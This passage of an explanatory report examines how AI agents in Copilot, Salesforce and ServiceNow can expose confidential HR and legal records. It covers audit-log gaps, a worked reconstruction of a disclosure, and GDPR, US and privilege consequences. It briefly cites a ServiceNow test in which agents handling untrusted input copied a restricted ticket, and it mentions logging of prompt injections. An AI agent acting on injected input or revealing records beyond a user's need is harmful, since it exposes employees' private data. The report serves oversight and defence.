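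*Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) reports a test of the fix that found the files in the new audit entries. This was a single test, but the tester was independent of both Korman and Microsoft. There is no sign that Microsoft restored the entries missing from before the fix.

The other gap was in the logging of changes to agents built in Copilot Studio. Knowles (2026), in *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio*, reports that from at least 29 August to 25 September 2025, Microsoft failed to log four kinds of change that its documentation listed as logged. These were sharing an agent with other users, changing how it authenticates them, changing its detailed conversation logging, and publishing a new version.

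This gap in the log would have hampered an investigation of Microsoft's imaginary help-desk agent. If its builder had shared it with the whole company in September 2025, the log might have shown that the builder used Copilot Studio that day, but not that they shared the agent. Someone with malicious intent could also have opened an agent to anonymous users without leaving a record of the change, though Knowles doesn't report that anyone did.

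Knowles works for Datadog, which sells software for monitoring logs. Datadog reported the gap on 2 September. Microsoft reproduced it, rated it "important" and fixed it by 5 October. Datadog retested it that month and found all four changes in the log, but in November changes to authentication and to conversation logging were missing again. Microsoft worked on another fix, but said on 2 March 2026 that its engineers could not reproduce the problem. Datadog was still seeing those two changes logged inconsistently when Knowles published the findings on 10 March.

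A customer's administrator can check this by changing the authentication setting on a harmless test agent, waiting a day for the log to update, and looking for the entry. One successful check wouldn't prove that the change is always logged, since Datadog saw the entries only some of the time.

### What Microsoft records now

Microsoft logs Copilot interactions automatically for customers that have auditing turned on. Each entry includes the user, the time, the application and, if an agent was involved, its name and ID. It also lists the files, emails and other resources that Copilot accessed, along with their sensitivity labels, and shows whether a policy blocked any of them. It can also record that Copilot detected a prompt injection in a resource.

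The list of resources includes files Copilot consulted while preparing an answer, some of which may have contributed nothing to the text the user saw. Office 365 for IT Pros reports a law firm's warning that opponents in a lawsuit might demand such files merely because Copilot consulted them.

The list of accessed resources can also omit a document the user already had open. In a sample entry for Copilot in Word, from Microsoft's *Copilot interaction events overview*, the list is empty and the open document appears in a separate field for the conversation's context. For a Teams conversation, that field can identify the channel. The investigator can then look up the channel's members, who could all have read the answer, but the entry doesn't show which of them did.

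The audit entry contains ID numbers for the question and the answer but not their text. Microsoft stores the text of Copilot Studio conversations separately, and an investigator with the right permissions can try to retrieve it through the compliance tool Data Security Posture Management for AI. Office 365 for IT Pros also found Copilot's full answers, in encoded form, in compliance records in the user's mailbox. A company can set a retention policy of zero days for this text, which protects employees' privacy but removes the best evidence of what an agent disclosed.

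Copilot Studio's logging also has gaps by design. Microsoft records a conversation only if the user has a Microsoft 365 licence, and it excludes some of the channels where a company can publish an agent. According to Knowles, conversations with people who haven't signed in don't produce the usual entry either. So if the help-desk agent has sign-in turned off, its owner may have no audit entry for the users they most need to identify.

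The audit log also covers only some of the changes administrators make to agents. Topedia's *Auditing Copilot agent changes with Microsoft Purview* found that it recorded changes to agents built in Copilot Studio, but not to Microsoft's ready-made agents, SharePoint agents or other companies' agents.

Topedia says Microsoft keeps audit data for up to 180 days, or up to 365 days with an E5 licence. By December 2026, the entries from both 2025 gaps would have expired under either limit. A company can investigate a suspected old disclosure only if it exported the log or arranged to keep it longer.

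### What Salesforce and ServiceNow record

Salesforce added session tracing, a detailed record of agent conversations, in November 2025, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Salesforce's *Your Agents Are Getting More Capable. Is Your Observability Tooling Keeping Up?* says the feature records what the user typed, the agent's decisions and actions, the language model's inputs and outputs, and the final answer. The record therefore includes the wording of the disclosure, which Microsoft's audit entry leaves out.

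A second feature, Agent Platform Tracing, records what the agent does behind the conversation. Scott (2026), in *Agent Platform Tracing*, shows the trace of an agent running a flow that searches customer accounts. The trace includes the flow's name, the record type and the number of records found (zero), but no record IDs. This is enough for debugging, the purpose Scott describes, but if the search had returned three HR notes, the trace alone wouldn't identify them. An investigator can use an ID shared by the two features to find the text sent to the model and look there for the notes' contents.

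Administrators have to turn both features on. Platform tracing doesn't fill in earlier activity, so a company that turns it on after Dana complains gets no trace of the conversation she complained about. The tool described in Salesforce's *Export Agentforce Session Tracing Data (Beta)* copies session records to other software, but only for sessions that began in the previous 72 hours. Salesforce may keep the underlying data longer, but the guide gives no retention period, so customers should confirm the period before relying on these records.

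Such a complete record is itself confidential. If an agent tells Marek about Dana's warning, the session trace contains his question, the answer and probably the text of the note. Salesforce no longer charges extra for this monitoring and suggests giving "every builder, ops owner and stakeholder" a direct view of what agents are doing. For an agent that handles HR or legal records, that would spread the disclosure to many more people. Shah and Kathrotia propose a safer approach, which is to store coded identifiers in the main log and keep the full text in an encrypted store or one with its own access controls.

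The details ServiceNow gives administrators about failed runs don't help them investigate a disclosure, because the run that disclosed the records succeeded. If the workflow ran as an AI user, as in Leo's case, the records it opened are likely to appear under that account, not Leo's name. Before giving an agent access to HR cases, a company could run the workflow on a test case and check whether the logs show who started it, which roles it still had after masking, and each record it read.

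| Record | How long it lasts | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's audit entries for Copilot | Up to 180 days, or 365 with E5 | Keep auditing on |
| Text of Copilot Studio conversations | Depends on the company's retention policy | Avoid a zero-day policy and give investigators permission to read it |
| Microsoft's log of other companies' AI applications | 180 days | Turn it on and pay by usage |
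| SharePoint's report on agents' access | 28 days | Turn on data collection, unless it has the Advanced Management licence |
| Salesforce session tracing | No period given; the export tool covers 72 hours | Turn it on in Setup |
| Salesforce platform tracing | No period given | Turn it on in Setup; earlier activity is not included |

Microsoft pauses data collection for the SharePoint report if nobody generates it for three months. This could easily happen at a company that looks at the report only after an incident.

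### Reconstructing the disclosure of Dana's warning

Suppose the HR officer also keeps a Word copy of Dana's warning in SharePoint, in a folder that somebody once shared with all staff. On 9 November, Marek asks Copilot whether Dana can cover his accounts. Two weeks later, Dana complains that her colleagues know about the warning, and an investigator searches the audit log for the file. This invented entry follows Microsoft's format, shortened and with names in place of most ID numbers:

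```
Time             9 November 2026, 10:14
Operation        CopilotInteraction
User             Marek
Application      Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat
Resources read   Final warning Dana.docx   (label: HR Confidential)
                 November rota.xlsx        (no label)
Thread           T81
Messages         M1 (prompt), M2 (response)
```

The log records only the HR officer opening the file directly. The Copilot entry shows that Copilot read the warning while answering a question from Marek's account. The entry doesn't prove that Copilot told him about the warning, since the answer could have come entirely from the rota.

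The investigator uses the thread number to look for the stored conversation. If the company has kept it, the conversation shows that Marek asked an innocent question and Copilot mentioned the warning. If a zero-day retention policy has deleted it, the investigator could ask Copilot the same question from a test account. A reply that mentioned the warning would show that the disclosure was possible, but the model might have worded its answer differently on 9 November.

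Next, the investigator checks the folder and finds it still open to all staff, which explains how Copilot could read the file for Marek. If somebody shared the folder two years ago, any log entry for that change has expired, so the investigator may never learn who did it or why.

| Question | What the investigator can establish |
|---|---|
| Who asked? | Marek's account |
| Which agent answered, and as whom? | Copilot Chat, with Marek's permissions |
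| Which records did it read? | The warning and the rota |
| What text did it show? | Recoverable only if the company kept the conversation |
| Who saw it? | Marek, presumably; the log can't identify anyone he told |
| Which permission allowed it? | Probably the folder's access for all staff, if nobody has changed it since |
| Who created that permission, and when? | Not recoverable once the entry has expired |

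Dana most wants to know how the rest of the team found out about the warning, and the log helps least with that. A search of the team chat might find Copilot's answer if Marek pasted it there, but if he mentioned it over lunch, the investigator will have to ask him. The log also can't show whether other colleagues had already learned of the warning elsewhere.

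## Legal exposure when the wrong employee sees a record

Dana's company may never find out how many colleagues heard about her final warning, but it can have legal duties as soon as one person reads the note without a good reason. Those duties depend on where the company operates and what the record contains. If the company is in the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about any identifiable person there, including a disciplinary note about an employee.

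### When a colleague's access is a breach

The GDPR defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to data being lost, destroyed or altered, or to "unauthorised disclosure of, or access to, personal data". The company could argue that no such breach occurred, because the folder's settings authorised all staff, including Marek, to read the warning, and nobody got past a security measure.

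That argument is weak. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, counts accidental disclosures and incidents that stay inside an organisation as breaches in its *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023). One of its examples is personal data sent to the wrong department by mistake. Article 32 of the GDPR also requires a company to make sure that its staff handle personal data only on its instructions, and nobody at the company asked Marek to read his colleagues' disciplinary notes. The folder's settings let him open the notes, but that is poor evidence that the company meant to authorise him to do so.

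It is harder to say whether a breach has occurred if the folder was open but nobody read the file. The GDPR's definition of a breach seems to require that a security failure lead to access or disclosure, which favours treating the open folder as a weakness the company caught in time. But the GDPR elsewhere describes "making available" as a form of disclosure. It is reasonable to conclude that no breach occurred if the audit log covers the whole period and shows no improper reads. If the older entries have expired, the company can't rule out access, and it is safer to record a breach.

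A company can break its security duties by leaving HR files open to everyone, even if no one ever reads them. But a breach doesn't prove that the company broke the law, since breaches can occur despite appropriate precautions, as the EDPB acknowledges.

### The main duties and the maximum fines

Four articles matter most when an agent shows an employee the wrong record.

| Article | What the company must do | Maximum fine |
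|---|---|---|
| 5 | Use only the personal data a purpose requires, and keep it secure | €20 million or 4% of turnover |
| 25 | Build those principles into its systems and default settings | €10 million or 2% of turnover |
| 32 | Take security measures that suit the risk | €10 million or 2% of turnover |
| 33 | Report breaches to the regulator unless they are unlikely to put anyone at risk, and keep a record of all of them | €10 million or 2% of turnover |

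Article 25 is the most specific about sharing. It says a company's default settings must not open personal data to an indefinite number of people. A folder that every employee can read unless somebody restricts it clearly goes against the purpose of the article, even if the company could argue that its 400 employees are a definite number.

The limit in each tier is the fixed amount or the percentage of the previous year's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In both tiers, the percentage is higher once turnover passes €500 million. A company with a turnover of €80 million faces limits of €20 million and €10 million, while one with a turnover of €2 billion faces limits of €80 million and €40 million. If the same conduct breaks several articles, the total fine can't exceed the limit for the most serious infringement.

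Kolhe, who wrote about agents in group chats, cites Articles 5 and 32 together and gives the possible fine as €20 million or 4%. That limit applies to Article 5, which Bird & Bird's *Guide to the GDPR administrative fines* lists in the higher tier, but a company that broke only Article 32 would face the lower limit. In practice this may not help the company much, because inadequate security usually breaks Article 5 too. Britain has kept the same two tiers since leaving the EU, with fixed amounts of £17.5 million and £8.7 million under its version of the fining rules, *General conditions for imposing administrative fines*.

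### The 72-hour notice

A company that has to report a breach must do so without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. Under the EDPB's guidelines, a company is aware once it is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data. It may first investigate briefly, and the 72 hours don't run during that time, but it has to start the investigation promptly.

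Suppose Dana complains on Monday 23 November. That afternoon, the investigator finds the log entry showing that Copilot read her warning while answering Marek. On Wednesday at 3 p.m., the investigator reads the stored conversation and sees that Copilot's answer disclosed the warning to him. If the reporting period starts then, it ends at 3 p.m. on Saturday, because weekends count. But a regulator could say that Monday's log entry was already good evidence that the system had used Dana's file for someone with no right to it. A cautious company would count from Monday and report by Thursday, adding details later if necessary.

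The company doesn't have to report a breach that is unlikely to put anyone's rights or interests at risk. The EDPB accepts that an organisation may trust some accidental recipients to leave the data alone and return it when told to, which can remove the need for a report. If Marek had told HR about the answer at once and kept it to himself, the company could reasonably have decided not to notify the regulator. But the whole sales team knows, and the EDPB lists humiliation and damage to reputation among the harms a breach can cause, so the company should report it.

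The company must also inform the people affected if the risk to them is high. There is no minimum number of people, since a breach can seriously harm even one. A warning about lateness might not pose a high risk, but one that mentioned Dana's treatment for depression probably would, because the EDPB tells companies to treat harm as likely when a breach reveals health data. Dana already knows that her colleagues found out, but she doesn't know how. The company would have to tell her what happened, the likely consequences and what it is doing about them.

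A company must keep a record of the breach even if it doesn't report it, including the cause, the data involved, the effects and the repair. The EDPB recommends also recording the reasons for not reporting. Poor logs are a weak excuse for missing a breach, because under the GDPR companies should have the means to establish promptly whether one has occurred. A regulator that discovers an unreported breach can penalise the company both for failing to report it and for the inadequate security that allowed it.

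### Hospitals fined for their own staff's access

Regulators have fined several organisations over records that were too easy for their own employees to open. The best-known decisions concern hospitals.

In 2018, the Haga Hospital in The Hague reported that staff had looked at a well-known patient's file. Dozens of them had no need to, according to the Dutch regulator Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Haga fined for inadequate internal security of patient records* (2019). Sources differ on the exact number. Taylor Wessing's *First Dutch GDPR fine for failing to ensure security of patient files* cites the hospital's own report that 197 employees had access to the file, 100 of them unlawfully. KPMG Law's *Hague hospital fined up to 760,000 euros* (2019) reports at least 85 who had no part in the patient's care. The lower number may come from the regulator's later investigation.

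The regulator fined the hospital €460,000. If the hospital didn't improve its security by 2 October 2019, it would have to pay another €100,000 every two weeks, up to €300,000. This explains the larger sum in KPMG Law's title. A court reduced the fine to €350,000 in 2021, according to the Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR penalties.

The same regulator fined OLVG, a hospital in Amsterdam, €440,000 in February 2021. Between 2018 and 2020, working students and other employees could open patient files, and the hospital didn't adequately check who looked at which file, the Enforcement Tracker reports. OLVG began regularly reviewing its access logs during the investigation and didn't appeal, according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines OLVG hospital for inadequate protection of medical records*.

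Portugal's regulator fined the Barreiro Montijo hospital €400,000 in July 2018, less than two months after the GDPR took effect. The hospital had 985 active doctor profiles but only 296 doctors, and its doctors could open every patient's file regardless of their speciality, according to Inside Privacy's *Portuguese hospital receives and contests 400,000 € fine for GDPR infringement*. Nine social workers also had access to clinical data. According to Techzine's *Portuguese hospital receives GDPR fine for inadequate patient data security*, €300,000 of the fine was for failing to respect patients' privacy and €100,000 was for inadequate data protection.

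Le Quotidien du Médecin's *400 000 euros d'amende pour un hôpital portugais* (November 2018) reported that the hospital had appealed, so the €400,000 the regulator imposed may not be what the hospital finally paid.

Of the three cases, Barreiro Montijo is the most relevant to companies that use AI agents. The Haga case began with staff who were curious about one patient. According to Bairrão's *First penalties imposed under the GDPR in Portugal*, the Portuguese decision penalised Barreiro Montijo for giving professionals indiscriminate access to far more data than they should have had. An employer with an HR folder open to all staff has made the same kind of mistake. By this reasoning, a regulator could fine that employer without finding anyone like Marek.

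The Dutch regulator also criticised Haga for not requiring a second proof of identity at login, but that wouldn't have kept the warning from Marek, who was using his own account. Log reviews that covered Copilot's reads might have caught the exposure.

All three hospitals held medical records, which the GDPR protects more strictly than ordinary personnel data. Their fines were between 2% and 5% of the relevant fixed limits. A company that exposed one disciplinary note and quickly corrected the folder's permissions could expect milder treatment, perhaps only a reprimand. Leniency would be less likely if the company had ignored repeated reports of open HR sites.

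### Regulators' guidance on AI agents

The hospital cases involved people using ordinary software. In February 2026, Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD, published *Agentic artificial intelligence*, which applies the GDPR to agents. The guidance suggests first imagining that a human assistant or an outside firm does the agent's job with the same data, then considering what the agent changes. If Marek had asked an HR assistant about cover and the assistant had mentioned Dana's final warning, the company would have had to answer for the disclosure, and it remains responsible if software does the assistant's job.

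The AEPD treats the lack of a proper data access policy as a threat, even when the use of the data is lawful. An agent with access to emails and meeting minutes can expose information about people who have nothing to do with the task. The agency therefore tells companies to define which sources an agent may use for each purpose, on a need-to-know basis, and to make sure the restrictions work. It also warns about employees who build agents outside company policy because the tools make it look easy.

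In one of its examples, an agent has to find out whether an employee is on the guest list for an event. The agent could download the whole list, or it could ask the organiser about that one person, which exposes nobody else. The cover action that returned only "available" or "unavailable" followed the same principle, and it would give the company a good answer if a regulator asked how the company had limited the use of HR notes.

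The AEPD also repeats a rule of thumb from cybersecurity. Without human supervision, an agent shouldn't process untrusted material, have access to sensitive information and take automatic actions all at once. The agents in AppOmni's ServiceNow test did all three when they copied a restricted ticket. The AEPD considers the rule a minimum, and an agent that follows it can still show an employee the wrong file.

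Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published a report on AI agents in January 2026. Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection* notes that the report is explicitly not formal guidance. Still, the ICO reminds organisations that they "must have a justifiable reason" for an agent to access and use personal information, according to NAVEX's *ICO report agentic AI opportunities and risks*. If an agent searched disciplinary notes to answer a question about holiday cover, the user's permission to see those notes would be a weak justification.

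Neither document decides a case, and courts may read the law differently. But both regulators apply existing rules to agents, so a company would be unwise to assume that the hospital decisions don't apply to it.

### American duties by type of record

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR, so if Dana worked there, the company's duties would depend largely on what the note said about her.

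Medical information has the clearest protection. Under the Americans with Disabilities Act, an employer that learns about a worker's health through a medical examination or inquiry must keep the information in a separate, confidential medical file. The employer may tell supervisors about necessary restrictions and adjustments. In the help-desk example, the colleague's manager could know that she needed a special chair, but the employer could be in breach if an agent disclosed her back surgery to the whole office. The Act may not protect a remark that a worker volunteers outside an examination or inquiry, so an employer may have different duties for two notes about the same illness.

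HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, generally doesn't cover these records, though many people expect it to. It applies to healthcare providers, health plans and certain firms that work with them, and it excludes the employment records they hold as employers. If a nurse is also a patient at the hospital where she works, HIPAA covers her patient file but not a sick note in the hospital's HR system.

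HIPAA's minimum-necessary rule requires a hospital to identify which staff need patients' health information and to make reasonable efforts to limit their access to what their work requires. The rule doesn't limit what a provider may receive for treatment, so a doctor's agent can have fairly wide access to the records of the doctor's own patients. But it is hard to justify letting a billing agent search full clinical notes when it needs only procedure codes.

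California residents, including a business's own employees, can sue the business over some data breaches. The law covers personal information that "is subject to unauthorized access and exfiltration, theft, or disclosure" because the business failed to maintain reasonable security. Kolhe argues that an agent's exposure of data inside a company could meet this standard. To agree, a court would have to accept that an employee's access was unauthorised even though the settings allowed it, and that showing data to a colleague amounts to disclosure. The employer would reply that the information never left the business. Because the law requires more than access, the claimant would have a weaker case if the employee only read the record than if they copied it or passed it on.

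The right to sue also covers only certain kinds of information, such as a name together with a Social Security number or medical details. An ordinary warning about missed sales targets wouldn't qualify. Where the law applies, Kolhe puts damages at $100 to $750 per consumer per incident, amounts that California adjusts for inflation. At those rates, if an agent disclosed the medical details of 400 employees, damages would range from $40,000 to $300,000.

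Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act also requires public companies to have adequate internal controls over financial reporting. Kolhe suggests that auditors could find a material weakness if an agent reveals confidential financial information to unauthorised employees. That seems doubtful if the agent can only read records. A material weakness means a reasonable possibility that the company's controls will miss a serious error in its accounts, and reading a forecast doesn't introduce an error. But auditors would have good reason to worry if the same careless permissions let the agent change entries. Seeing results early also creates a risk of insider trading, which other laws cover.

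### Why wide circulation can weaken legal privilege

If the wrong employee sees a legal memo, the company may lose its privilege, the right to withhold legal advice from an opponent in court. When an opponent challenges a claim of privilege, American courts often ask whether the people who received the advice needed it for their jobs. A related doctrine in the United States, called work product, protects material that a party prepares for litigation.

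An opponent who learns that a memo was open to the whole company can argue that the company didn't treat it as confidential. The company can reply that nobody decided to circulate the memo, and that the privilege belongs to the company, so a junior employee who finds the memo can't waive it. This reply is convincing if one person saw the memo through a mistake that the company then corrected, but much less so if the company had known for two years that its legal site was open to everyone.

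Federal Rule of Evidence 502(b) covers accidental disclosures made in a federal proceeding or to a federal office or agency. The privilege survives if the disclosure was inadvertent, the holder took reasonable steps to prevent it, and the holder promptly took reasonable steps to correct the mistake. The rule doesn't apply when an agent shows a memo to a colleague, but it could apply later if the company is sued and hands over a batch of Copilot conversations, one of which quotes the memo. The company's opponent could then ask what precautions it had taken, and the answer would have to include that the folder was left open.

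### Harleysville and the unprotected link

The closest American case is *Harleysville Insurance Co. v. Holding Funeral Home*, in which an insurer was disputing a claim for fire damage. eDiscovery Daily's *After Objection, No Waiver of Privilege* recounts how an investigator at Nationwide, which owned Harleysville, put surveillance video in an online Box folder in September 2015. The investigator emailed the National Insurance Crime Bureau a link to the folder. Anyone with the link could open the folder without a password.

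Seven months later, the investigator put the entire claims file in the same folder for Harleysville's own lawyers. The bureau was then subpoenaed and gave its files, including the old email, to the funeral home's lawyers. Those lawyers followed the link, downloaded the claims file and didn't tell Harleysville's lawyers, who found out in October 2016 when they saw the file among documents they had received from their opponents.

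In February 2017, a magistrate judge ruled that Harleysville had waived its attorney-client privilege. She compared its conduct to leaving the claims file on a bench, according to Coverage Opinions' *Insurer Sends Claims File, Using Non-Password Protected Link, Waives Attorney-Client Privilege* (2017). But on 2 October 2017, District Judge James Jones sustained Harleysville's objections, and Cook's *Inadvertent Disclosure of the Claim File* lists the earlier decision as vacated. The case therefore doesn't support a warning that an open link destroys privilege, because the court overturned that part of it.

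Judge Jones found that the precautions were reasonable. Neither search engines nor Box's own search function could find the folder, so in practice the long web address worked like a password. He also found that the disclosure wasn't extensive and that Harleysville had acted quickly. Its lawyers learned of the disclosure on 27 October and asked their opponents to destroy the material on 1 November. He barred the funeral home's lawyers from using the file but didn't remove them from the case.

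This reasoning is less reassuring for a company that uses an AI agent. Harleysville kept its privilege partly because nobody could find the file by searching, which is how an agent finds files. If a legal memo is on a SharePoint site open to all staff, Copilot can find it for anyone who asks a related question, so the company can't claim that the address works like a password. A memo shared through a company-wide link is closer to the file in the Harleysville folder, because Copilot doesn't use it for an employee who hasn't opened the link. Both situations still differ from Harleysville's, because the insurer's file reached its opponent, while the memo has so far reached only the company's own staff.

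### The memo about the finance director

Suppose the lawyer investigating the finance director's expenses writes a memo assessing the evidence and saves it in the Salesforce case. Because of the badly written support rule, a support worker who asks the agent for urgent cases gets a summary that includes the lawyer's advice.

If the company acts quickly, it will probably keep its privilege, because the support worker is an employee who had no authority to give it up and saw the memo by accident. The company should narrow the rule, ask the worker to delete the answer and not discuss it, and record what it did and when. Leaving the rule in place for another month because the worker seems trustworthy would damage the company's position.

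The finance director is a more dangerous reader. If the agent gives him the memo, he learns what evidence the company has before anyone interviews him, and he may use the memo if he later sues over his dismissal. He could argue that a senior officer was entitled to read the company's legal advice. The company would answer that this advice concerned a possible dispute with him, so it should have been kept from him in particular. The company probably has the better argument, but it would have to make that argument in court after he had read the memo.

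A guest sharing rule that opened the case to the internet would be worse, because a journalist or an opposing lawyer could download the memo. The company would then need to show that its precautions were reasonable, and a rule that published every case marked "Confirmed" would be hard to defend.

In the EU, the memo also counts as personal data about the finance director. Showing the allegations to a support worker can therefore be a reportable breach even if the memo is still privileged, and the 72-hour reporting deadline may pass while the lawyers are still discussing privilege. The company has to describe the breach to the regulator but doesn't need to attach the lawyer's advice.

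### Who answers, the customer or the vendor

Under the GDPR, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data is the controller, and a firm that handles the data on its behalf is a processor. According to the AEPD, a company that uses an agent remains the controller, and an outside firm that provides the agent as a service is normally its processor. Turner reports that the ICO also warns that responsibility lies with organisations that adopt agents as well as with developers. A regulator will therefore usually look first at the company using the agent.

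When the permissions are wrong, the vendor can argue that it did what the customer told it to. A processor has to follow the controller's instructions, and access settings are among the clearest instructions a customer gives. If Salesforce had ignored the rule that shared Dana's warning with the sales team, it would also have ignored rules that other customers had written correctly. Article 25 makes the controller responsible for choosing protective default settings, so a customer that buys a product with loose defaults has to change them.

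A customer that received warnings about oversharing and didn't check its HR folders has a weak defence if it blames the vendor. Its best argument is that Article 32 gives processors their own duty of security. Vendors know that permissions are often too broad, as Microsoft's warnings about oversharing show, so a vendor that sells a tool for searching everything an employee can open could foresee that it would find confidential records. This is a good argument for better warnings and defaults.

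The customer is in a much stronger legal position when its settings were right and the software failed to apply them. The Copilot Chat fault was such a case, though customers would have struggled to show that it harmed anyone.

| Cause of the exposure | Who has the weaker position | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| An employee shares an HR folder with all staff | Customer | The software applied the customer's own setting |
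| A builder publishes an agent that uses the builder's login | Customer | The builder works for the customer, though a poor default or warning would help its case |
| A software fault ignores a correct restriction | Vendor | The vendor didn't follow the customer's instruction |
| Missing log entries hide a disclosure | Depends on the cause | The vendor answers for a fault, the customer for logging it never turned on |

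A fault in a vendor's product doesn't relieve the customer of its duty to notify. The vendor, as processor, has to tell the customer, as controller, about a breach without undue delay, and the customer then has to decide whether to report it. If the vendor considers the fault too minor to mention, as Microsoft did with the gap in its Copilot audit log, the customer may not learn that it has anything to investigate.

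The GDPR requires a contract between the controller and the processor. The processor must agree to act only on documented instructions, keep the data secure, help the controller deal with breaches and allow audits. A customer should also look for a fixed deadline for reporting faults, access to logs for long enough to investigate, and advance notice of changes to default settings. The AEPD warns that online services often change their terms or functions without notice, so a review at the time of purchase isn't enough.

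Software contracts commonly cap the vendor's liability. If the invented company pays €100,000 a year for its agent and the cap is one year's fees, a fault that costs the company €350,000 leaves €250,000 that it can't recover from the vendor. The cap applies only between the two companies, so Dana can still claim compensation from her employer, and from the vendor too if the vendor broke its own duties. If both are responsible for the same harm, she can recover the full amount from either, and the companies then divide it between themselves.
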